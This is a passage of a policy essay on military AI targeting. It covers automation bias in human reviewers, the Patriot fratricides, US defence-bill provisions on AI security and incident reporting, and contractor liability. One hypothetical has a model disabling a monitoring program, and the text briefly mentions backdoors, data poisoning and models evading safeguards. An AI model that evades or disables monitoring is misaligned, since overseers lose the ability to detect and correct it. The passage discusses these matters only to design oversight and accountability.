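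The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace picture, which might have contradicted their screen. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

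Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that operation was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that this design suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

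The automation also did its main job. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Requiring crews to wait for a second source might have saved the Tornado but let a missile through. The lesson for a machine-learning component is more about evidence than speed, because on the night the Tornado was lost, the crew's main source for checking the software's answer was the software itself.

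### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, studied it with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants gave a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

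Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a new targeter worse at review, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard and when they had heard that the adviser was highly competent.

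*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice in decisions about whether to kill. Participants briefly saw pictures of people marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a recommendation, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Participants knew the decisions were simulated, but the researchers had shown them pictures of civilian casualties beforehand and asked them to treat the simulation seriously.

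Professional training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, and was free to ignore the advice and consult other sources. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%.

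The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people suggestions from an AI system to check. Some only had to flag an error, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to correct errors put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI found more errors. A similar effect of task design seems likely if a targeter can accept a target with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

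None of these studies observed trained targeters in combat, and a soldier who may kill someone has more reason to be careful than an online volunteer. But a soldier is also more tired and has less time. The experimental results match the findings of the Patriot inquiries closely enough that the army should assume its reviewers will miss many errors until it has measured how many they miss.

### What a reviewer adds, in numbers

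Suppose, for illustration, that a model recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer with independent information, such as live video from another aircraft, misses 40 of the errors, while a reviewer who sees only the model's display misses 90.

Reviewers also reject some correct targets. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct targets the reviewer rejects, then the share of approved targets that are wrong is

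e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Let the first reviewer reject 5% of the correct targets and the second 1%.

| | No review | Model's display only | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Correct targets rejected | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 9.2% | 4.5% |

The display-only reviewer barely improves on having no reviewer, though both reviewers would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every target. The better reviewer, however, wrongly refuses 45 targets. If those targets are depots, the army can look again the next day, but if they are incoming missiles, the refusals could kill more people than the 60 avoided errors would have.

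Information is independent only if it does not share the model's mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewer also consults. The reviewer cannot catch those 30. If he catches 60% of the other 70, he stops 42 errors and lets 58 through. The school in Minab may have been an error of this kind.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 40 get through. If a better model makes only 10 errors and the catch rate drops to 30%, 7 get through, but the reviewer has caught only 3. Improving the model therefore makes strikes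 safer but review less useful, at least against ordinary errors. Review may still be the only safeguard against a backdoor, and the reviewer will by then be out of practice.

### What review needs

Reviewers first need enough time to check each target. Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. An army with 20 reviewers can properly examine 960 targets a day, so it should accept no more than about that many from the model. If it lets the queue grow instead, the reviewers will spend less time checking each target.

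The Patriot crew's experience and the arithmetic both suggest that reviewers need independent information. For the armed drone, this could be an image from a different sensor, a recent report from troops nearby, or a map that somebody has checked since its last update. Targeting experts quoted in the Bloomberg report suggest that software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. The reviewer should also record an opinion before seeing the model's label. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study did this and still changed their minds, so it may not prevent automation bias, but it leaves a record of how often the model changed someone's mind.

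A reviewer needs authority to refuse, and refusing must not take more effort than accepting. A junior analyst who has to justify every rejection to a colonel, but no approvals, will soon start to favour approval. The army could require a short written reason for both. It could also let any reviewer suspend the model after several similar errors, which is when a hidden fault in the weights is most likely to become apparent.

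Reviewers cannot improve if they never find out when they were wrong. In combat, feedback is slow and incomplete, because investigators may never visit the site of a strike. The army can give reviewers some feedback in exercises by mixing known errors into the recommendations. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The test should include database errors and triggers that fool the model, since a reviewer who is good at spotting a mislabelled tractor may still miss an error caused by an outdated map.

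The Senate draft's records of target selections and near misses would help with this if they also showed what the reviewer saw and how long the decision took. Without those details, an investigator looking into a bad strike would learn only that someone had approved the target.

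## Contracts, reporting duties and liability: who answers when a model fails

The person who approved a mistaken drone strike was only the last one involved. Others chose the training images, reported the test scores, set the detector's threshold and accepted the drone for service, and any of them may have caused the error. Whether they are held responsible depends on what their contracts required, what they had a duty to report, who accepted the risk, and whom the courts allow to be sued.

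### Three sections of the 2026 defence act

The act that banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems also has three sections on the AI that the Pentagon keeps.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to set up a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats such as malicious code in saved model files, tampering, hijacking through hidden instructions, and supply-chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary must then review how well the department's existing practices work and report to Congress, including on the risks from AI that staff use without authorisation.

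Section 1513 requires the Secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, then amend the defence procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework has to address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, insider threats and theft, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. It covers weights, training data and evaluation software as well as code. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of these security measures against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

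The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new framework to influence AI security well beyond defence, because the Pentagon buys so much (*CMMC For AI?*, 2026). The title refers to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for assessing how contractors protect certain kinds of sensitive data. Congress wants the framework to extend this and similar schemes where feasible.

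Section 1533 creates a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a standard method for assessing how well models work, including performance standards, test procedures and documentation requirements. The Secretary must use this method to assess every "major" AI system. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a major system must have at least 500 users a year within the department and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

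Maven, with more than 100,000 users, should easily qualify. The invented surveillance drone's detector would fall below the threshold if the army were American and 120 operators and analysts used it, even if the army later armed the drone. The number of users is a poor measure of a weapon's risk, because a few operators can do a great deal of damage.

Section 1513 has a different gap, because it applies only to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. That includes the drone's prime contractor but not the aerial-imagery firm, which has a contract only with the prime. The department could require the prime to pass the duties down, but the section does not require it to. And even perfect security would not stop a firm from accidentally mislabelling some of its pictures.

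### Which deadlines were met

| Deadline | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Put the AI security policy in place | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contract framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on different uses of AI | 1533 |
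| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major systems | 1533 |
| None | Finish the contract framework | 1513 |

The first four deadlines have passed, and there is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon met any of them. It may still have done so, since none of the three sections requires publication and the reports go to congressional committees. But contractors cannot follow a framework they have not seen, and the only provision without a completion date is the one that would bind them directly.

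The Pentagon has also kept its newer AI agreements private. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth and seven technology companies to ask what limits their agreements for classified networks contain. According to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*, she complained that Congress had received no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those companies promised anything about accuracy, testing or notice of faults.

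### Incident reporting and rapid deployment in the 2027 act

The House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central programme for reporting AI failures. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, seriously degrades a mission or could foreseeably have done significant harm. Exploitable weaknesses would also have to be reported, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

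Under this definition, the army would have to report that the drone labelled a school bus as a military lorry, even if the operator noticed in time. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are usually much more common than disasters. If 20 units each see the error once, each may dismiss it as a one-off, but an official who receives all 20 reports can see a pattern.

That official would sort reports by whether they need a response locally, from the programme concerned, or across the whole department. In the last case, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that its safeguards were in place before anyone continued to use the system. The Secretary would not publish individual reports, but would send Congress an unclassified summary every year from 2027 to 2031.

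The draft protects people who report in good faith, including employees of subcontractors at any level. An engineer at the aerial-imagery firm could therefore tell the Pentagon about mislabelled pictures without going through the prime contractor. But the draft prohibits retaliation only "on the basis of that report alone". It would not stop the army from cancelling a contract because of the fault itself, so a firm with a serious fault would still have a reason to stay silent. Lawyers at the firm Wiley warn in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that contractors may also hesitate to show the government unfinished models if they have to report every weakness in them.

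The House committee also approved a "rapid deployment framework", which MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes as a way to speed up security approval and deployment on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. The two proposals can work together if field reports reach the people approving the next version. If approvals speed up and reporting does not, the Pentagon will find out about faults later, when more people are using the model.

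The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after an attempt to begin debate in the Senate failed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists incident reporting among the House bill's provisions. The Senate committee's bill has a different emphasis, calling for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and a more uniform process for approving the security of computer systems (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).

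Committee staff began reconciling the two bills in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December negotiators expected to release the compromise within days. Until they release it, nobody outside the talks can be sure that either AI provision has survived.

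### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The House's programme would mostly collect failures that the Pentagon and its contractors notice in the Pentagon's own systems. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026 to find out about failures that the largest AI developers have noticed in their own systems. The bill has gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

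The bill would cover companies that meet two conditions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes what these companies would have to disclose:

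- their security practices, and who has access to the weights and to training;
- known or suspected theft, sabotage or unauthorised access;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted without instructions or otherwise behaved in a concerning way.

They would submit the information when they bid for a contract and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete. They would have to tell the Pentagon about any incident that threatens national security, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is "material".

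The word "material" gives companies some discretion over when to report. Suppose engineers see a model disable a monitoring program on 1 March, spend three weeks reproducing the behaviour, and agree on 22 March that it is material. The company could report on 29 March and meet the deadline, although the Pentagon had used the model for four weeks without knowing about the behaviour. A stricter rule would count the deadline from the first sighting, but the Pentagon might then receive hundreds of reports about odd behaviour that turned out to be harmless.

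Banks is mainly concerned about spies and disloyal employees. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that an insider could steal weights or plant a backdoor, and cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. He identified no new case at the companies working with the Pentagon, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". In the House, Representative Ronny Jackson offered a weaker alternative, an amendment under which the Pentagon would only issue security advice, which no contractor would have to follow (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

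The bill might help little in the drone's case. A prime contractor with a $40 million order would fall below the threshold. If its AI contracts were larger and the drone used a base model from one of the big developers, the contractor would have to report on a model whose training it never saw. It could disclose who handled its own copy, but probably not who had access to the original training run.

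### What outside assessors can see and publish

A company's certificate is a statement it makes about itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now also give outsiders internal access, though no law requires them to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

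OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They publish their own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Banks–Gillibrand bill | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the model? | The company | People from another organisation |
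| Is it compulsory? | Yes, if the bill passes | No |
| Who learns the results? | The Pentagon, and Congress in serious cases | The public, apart from redactions |
| How quickly? | Within 72 hours or seven days | When the assessors publish |

The two approaches complement each other. An assessor may notice a problem that the company has overlooked or played down, but a report published months after a model is stolen comes too late to help the unit using it. The Pentagon could ask for both, and could require a developer to send it the assessors' unredacted findings, since the redacted details may include those a military user most needs. Neither approach would cover how a model behaves inside a particular weapon, which the assessors would have no reason to test.

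### The official who accepts the risk

However much a supplier discloses, somebody in government has to decide whether to use the system. For the security of a computer system, that person is the authorising official. The Pentagon's procedure, the Risk Management Framework, works roughly as follows:

1. The system's owner works out how much harm a breach would do.
2. The owner chooses and installs security controls, such as access limits and activity logs.
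3. Assessors test the controls and list the weaknesses.
4. The authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and grants, limits or refuses an authorisation to operate.
5. The owner monitors the system and reports changes.

The fourth step assigns responsibility. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the department's behalf, which a contractor cannot do for him. The official can also attach conditions, such as limiting use of the system to one division and requiring the contractor to fix certain faults within 60 days.

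Congress has been trying to make these decisions faster. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 1521 of the 2026 act requires time limits for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems. A time limit is reasonable when paperwork causes the delay, but it becomes a problem when the official is waiting for the supplier to provide evidence about a model, unless the official can refuse authorisation without being penalised.

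### The Army's memo on its command system

In September 2025 an authorising official put in writing his concerns about Next Generation Command and Control, an Army prototype that connects soldiers, sensors and commanders through shared software. Anduril, a defence technology company, led the prototype's development under a contract of about $100 million, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

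In a memo that Breaking Defense and Reuters reported that October, the official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". He warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. One outside application had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others under review had more than 200 each.

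The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and fix weaknesses. Anduril called the report an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

All three replies may be true. Faults are expected in an early prototype, and an official who lists them is doing his job. Palantir's statement also shows how responsibility can be spread among many suppliers, since each can defend its own part while the Army remains exposed through someone else's. The missing activity logs were perhaps the most serious fault for anyone trying to establish responsibility later, because without them an investigator could not determine who had seen or changed what.

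The memo concerned security, and the Army could not have learned from it how often a model in the system gave wrong answers. The Pentagon handles the risk of accidents separately. Under its safety standard for weapons, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, and the grade determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

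For the armed drone, a security official might therefore accept the risk that an intruder alters the model, a safety official the risk of an accident, and a commander the risk of a particular attack. A detector that mistakes a farm lorry for a military one does not clearly fall under any of these risks. The security official may consider it the testers' responsibility, the safety official may consider it a matter of tactics, and the commander may assume that the other two have dealt with it.

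### Named officials in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence tries to prevent such gaps by naming people in advance. Its directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), requires the main organisations within British defence to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer oversees how the organisation applies the ministry's AI principles, one of which is that human responsibility for an AI system must be clear throughout its life. The officer has to consider ethics, safety and reliability across the organisation's AI, whereas an American authorising official, who is also a named person, mainly answers for the security of individual systems.

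In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to show that it was safe, had been a paperwork exercise full of errors. Many people had worked on it, and each had assumed that others were checking it. The Ministry of Defence then made named senior officers personally accountable for risks to life in flying.

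A named officer cannot later claim that the matter belonged to another department. The ministry can also ask that officer, before the drone flies, who decided that the test pictures were good enough. But naming an officer does not supply the missing evidence about a model, and an officer who oversees 200 AI projects may know little about any of them.

Gillibrand proposed something closer to this for the United States in June 2026. Under her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, an official of at least under secretary rank would have to approve in writing any AI that supports lethal targeting. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using that kind of AI and identify "the accountable human decision-makers and operators". The bill would therefore cover targeting software like Maven, which is probably not subject to the senior review for autonomous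 weapons.

### When a supplier lies about performance

The False Claims Act is the strongest American remedy when a supplier has misled the government. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot avoid liability by refusing to look at its own test results. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay.

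Suppose the army pays $20 million for 100 drones after the aerial-imagery firm reports that its detector finds 95% of vehicles in desert pictures. The firm had measured only 80%, and drones that perform at that level are worth $14 million, so the army has lost $6 million. Under the False Claims Act, the firm is liable for three times that loss, or $18 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who exposes the fraud by suing on the government's behalf can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, which would be $2.7 million to $5.4 million of the $18 million.

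The US False Claims Act can apply to companies far up a supply chain. The Japanese company Toyobo made Zylon, a fibre that other companies wove into bulletproof vests for American police. The US government alleged that Toyobo knew the fibre weakened quickly in heat and humidity and had published misleading data about it. Toyobo had not sold the vests to the government, but in 2018 it agreed to pay $66 million to settle the case, without admitting liability.

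New reporting duties would make the act easier to use. If a company certifies every 90 days that it has disclosed all concerning behaviour, and its engineers' messages show otherwise, the government has a specific false statement to rely on. At present, a supplier that promises only "advanced AI capabilities" has said almost nothing that anyone could prove false.

However, an honest error is not fraud. If the firm carefully tested its detector on pictures that happened to be too easy, its score was true and the act does not apply. The army may then have a claim for breach of contract, but the usual inspection clause makes its acceptance of the goods final except in cases such as fraud or a latent defect. A latent defect is one that existed at delivery and that a reasonable inspection would have missed. A backdoor would probably qualify, but a weakness in snow that the army could have found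 with a few hundred pictures would not.

### The government contractor defence

The False Claims Act compensates the government. Injured soldiers and bereaved families would normally sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court limited such suits in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed off the Virginia coast. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

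By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three things are true:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs, such as between safety and combat performance, that Congress had left to the government. If juries could hold contractors liable for building what the government chose, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices. The Court included the third condition because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide what they knew. William Brennan dissented, arguing that Congress had repeatedly declined to give contractors such protection and that the Court should not do so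 itself.

It is much harder to say what the government approved when it accepted a detector than when an official approved an engineer's drawing of a hatch. A contract that requires the drone to find 90% of military vehicles and wrongly mark no more than 3% of civilian ones specifies a result. Nobody in the government chose the model's hundred million weights or the behaviour that led to a particular mistake. A court could well decide that the contractor made the design choices and that its defence fails. The contractor has a better case if the army reviewed the training data, set the detection threshold and accepted the known trade-off between missed and false targets.

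The defence in *Boyle* may not protect companies that sell ready-made models. The Court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. If the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has shown no particular interest in that feature, and the defence does not apply. An army that buys an existing vehicle detector from a catalogue is in much the same position.

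Under the second condition, a single death does not show whether the product met its specification. If the detector wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles, it conforms to the 3% limit, and the lorry it wrongly marked is one of the errors the army agreed to accept. The family would need evidence of the detector's overall error rate, which the army and the contractor hold and may keep secret.

The condition about warnings covers only dangers the supplier knew of. A prime contractor that finds its detector confuses covered farm lorries with military ones meets the condition by telling the army. A contractor that never tested covered lorries also meets it, because it had nothing to disclose. The rule therefore discourages concealment but does little to reward testing. A contract can correct this by listing the tests a supplier must run and requiring it to hand over all the results.

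### A farm lorry marked as a target

Now suppose the army has armed its drone. The detector labels a tarpaulin-covered lorry as military. The operator looks at the picture for 15 seconds and approves the attack, which kills four farm workers. The fault could have begun in several places.

| Where the fault began | Who might answer | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The commercial seller labelled covered farm lorries as military | The seller, to the aerial-imagery firm | The sales contract may cap damages at the price of the pictures |
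| The base model had learned to ignore what lorries carry | The technology company | It released the weights free and without a warranty |
| The packaging company's compression made two kinds of lorry look alike | The packaging company, to the prime contractor | Nobody kept test results from before and after |
| The prime contractor set the threshold too low | The prime contractor, to the army | The army may have asked for fewer missed targets |
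| The official accepted tests with no covered lorries in them | The official, to superiors | The risk may have fallen between two officials' duties |
| The operator approved the target too quickly | The operator and the commander | They followed their training, and the display gave no reason for doubt |

The army's best claim is against the prime contractor, the only company with which it has a contract. The prime may then try to recover its loss from the aerial-imagery firm, which may try the commercial seller, but the claim can shrink at every step. If the army's $5 million loss is passed to the imagery firm, but the seller's contract limits its liability to the $30,000 that the firm paid for the pictures, the firm absorbs almost all of the loss. The seller, whose mistake caused the deaths, then has little financial reason to label more carefully.

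Several small faults may also have combined. Perhaps 3% of the seller's labels were wrong, compression slightly raised the scores of covered lorries, and the threshold was just low enough for this lorry's score to pass it. If any one of these faults had been absent, the lorry would have gone unmarked. To prove this, an investigator would have to retrain the model with corrected labels and run both the compressed and uncompressed versions on the drone's video. That requires the original pictures, the training settings, every version of the weights and the recording from the flight. If one company has deleted its files, each of the others can blame the step those files would have documented.

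A person who knew about the fault is easier to hold responsible. If the aerial-imagery firm had an internal report on covered lorries and left it out of its test sheet, the government could sue under the False Claims Act. If an officer had received the report and ignored it, the army could discipline him. Responsibility is hardest to assign when everybody worked competently by the standards of the time and the model still failed.

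The workers' families would have very little chance in an American court. US law generally bars claims against the government over wartime combat or injuries suffered abroad, and manufacturers have shared that protection. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried the highly automated Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that made Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims, holding that those who direct force in combat, and the makers of their weapons, owe no duty of care to the people they attack, even by mistake. The United States later compensated the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Other courts have since disagreed about how far the protection for contractors extends.

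Military discipline may not hold anyone responsible either. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through Kabul that analysts believed was carrying explosives for the Islamic State. It belonged to an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inspector general found that people had misinterpreted the evidence but had not broken the law. The Pentagon decided not to punish anyone, even though people rather than a model had misidentified the car.
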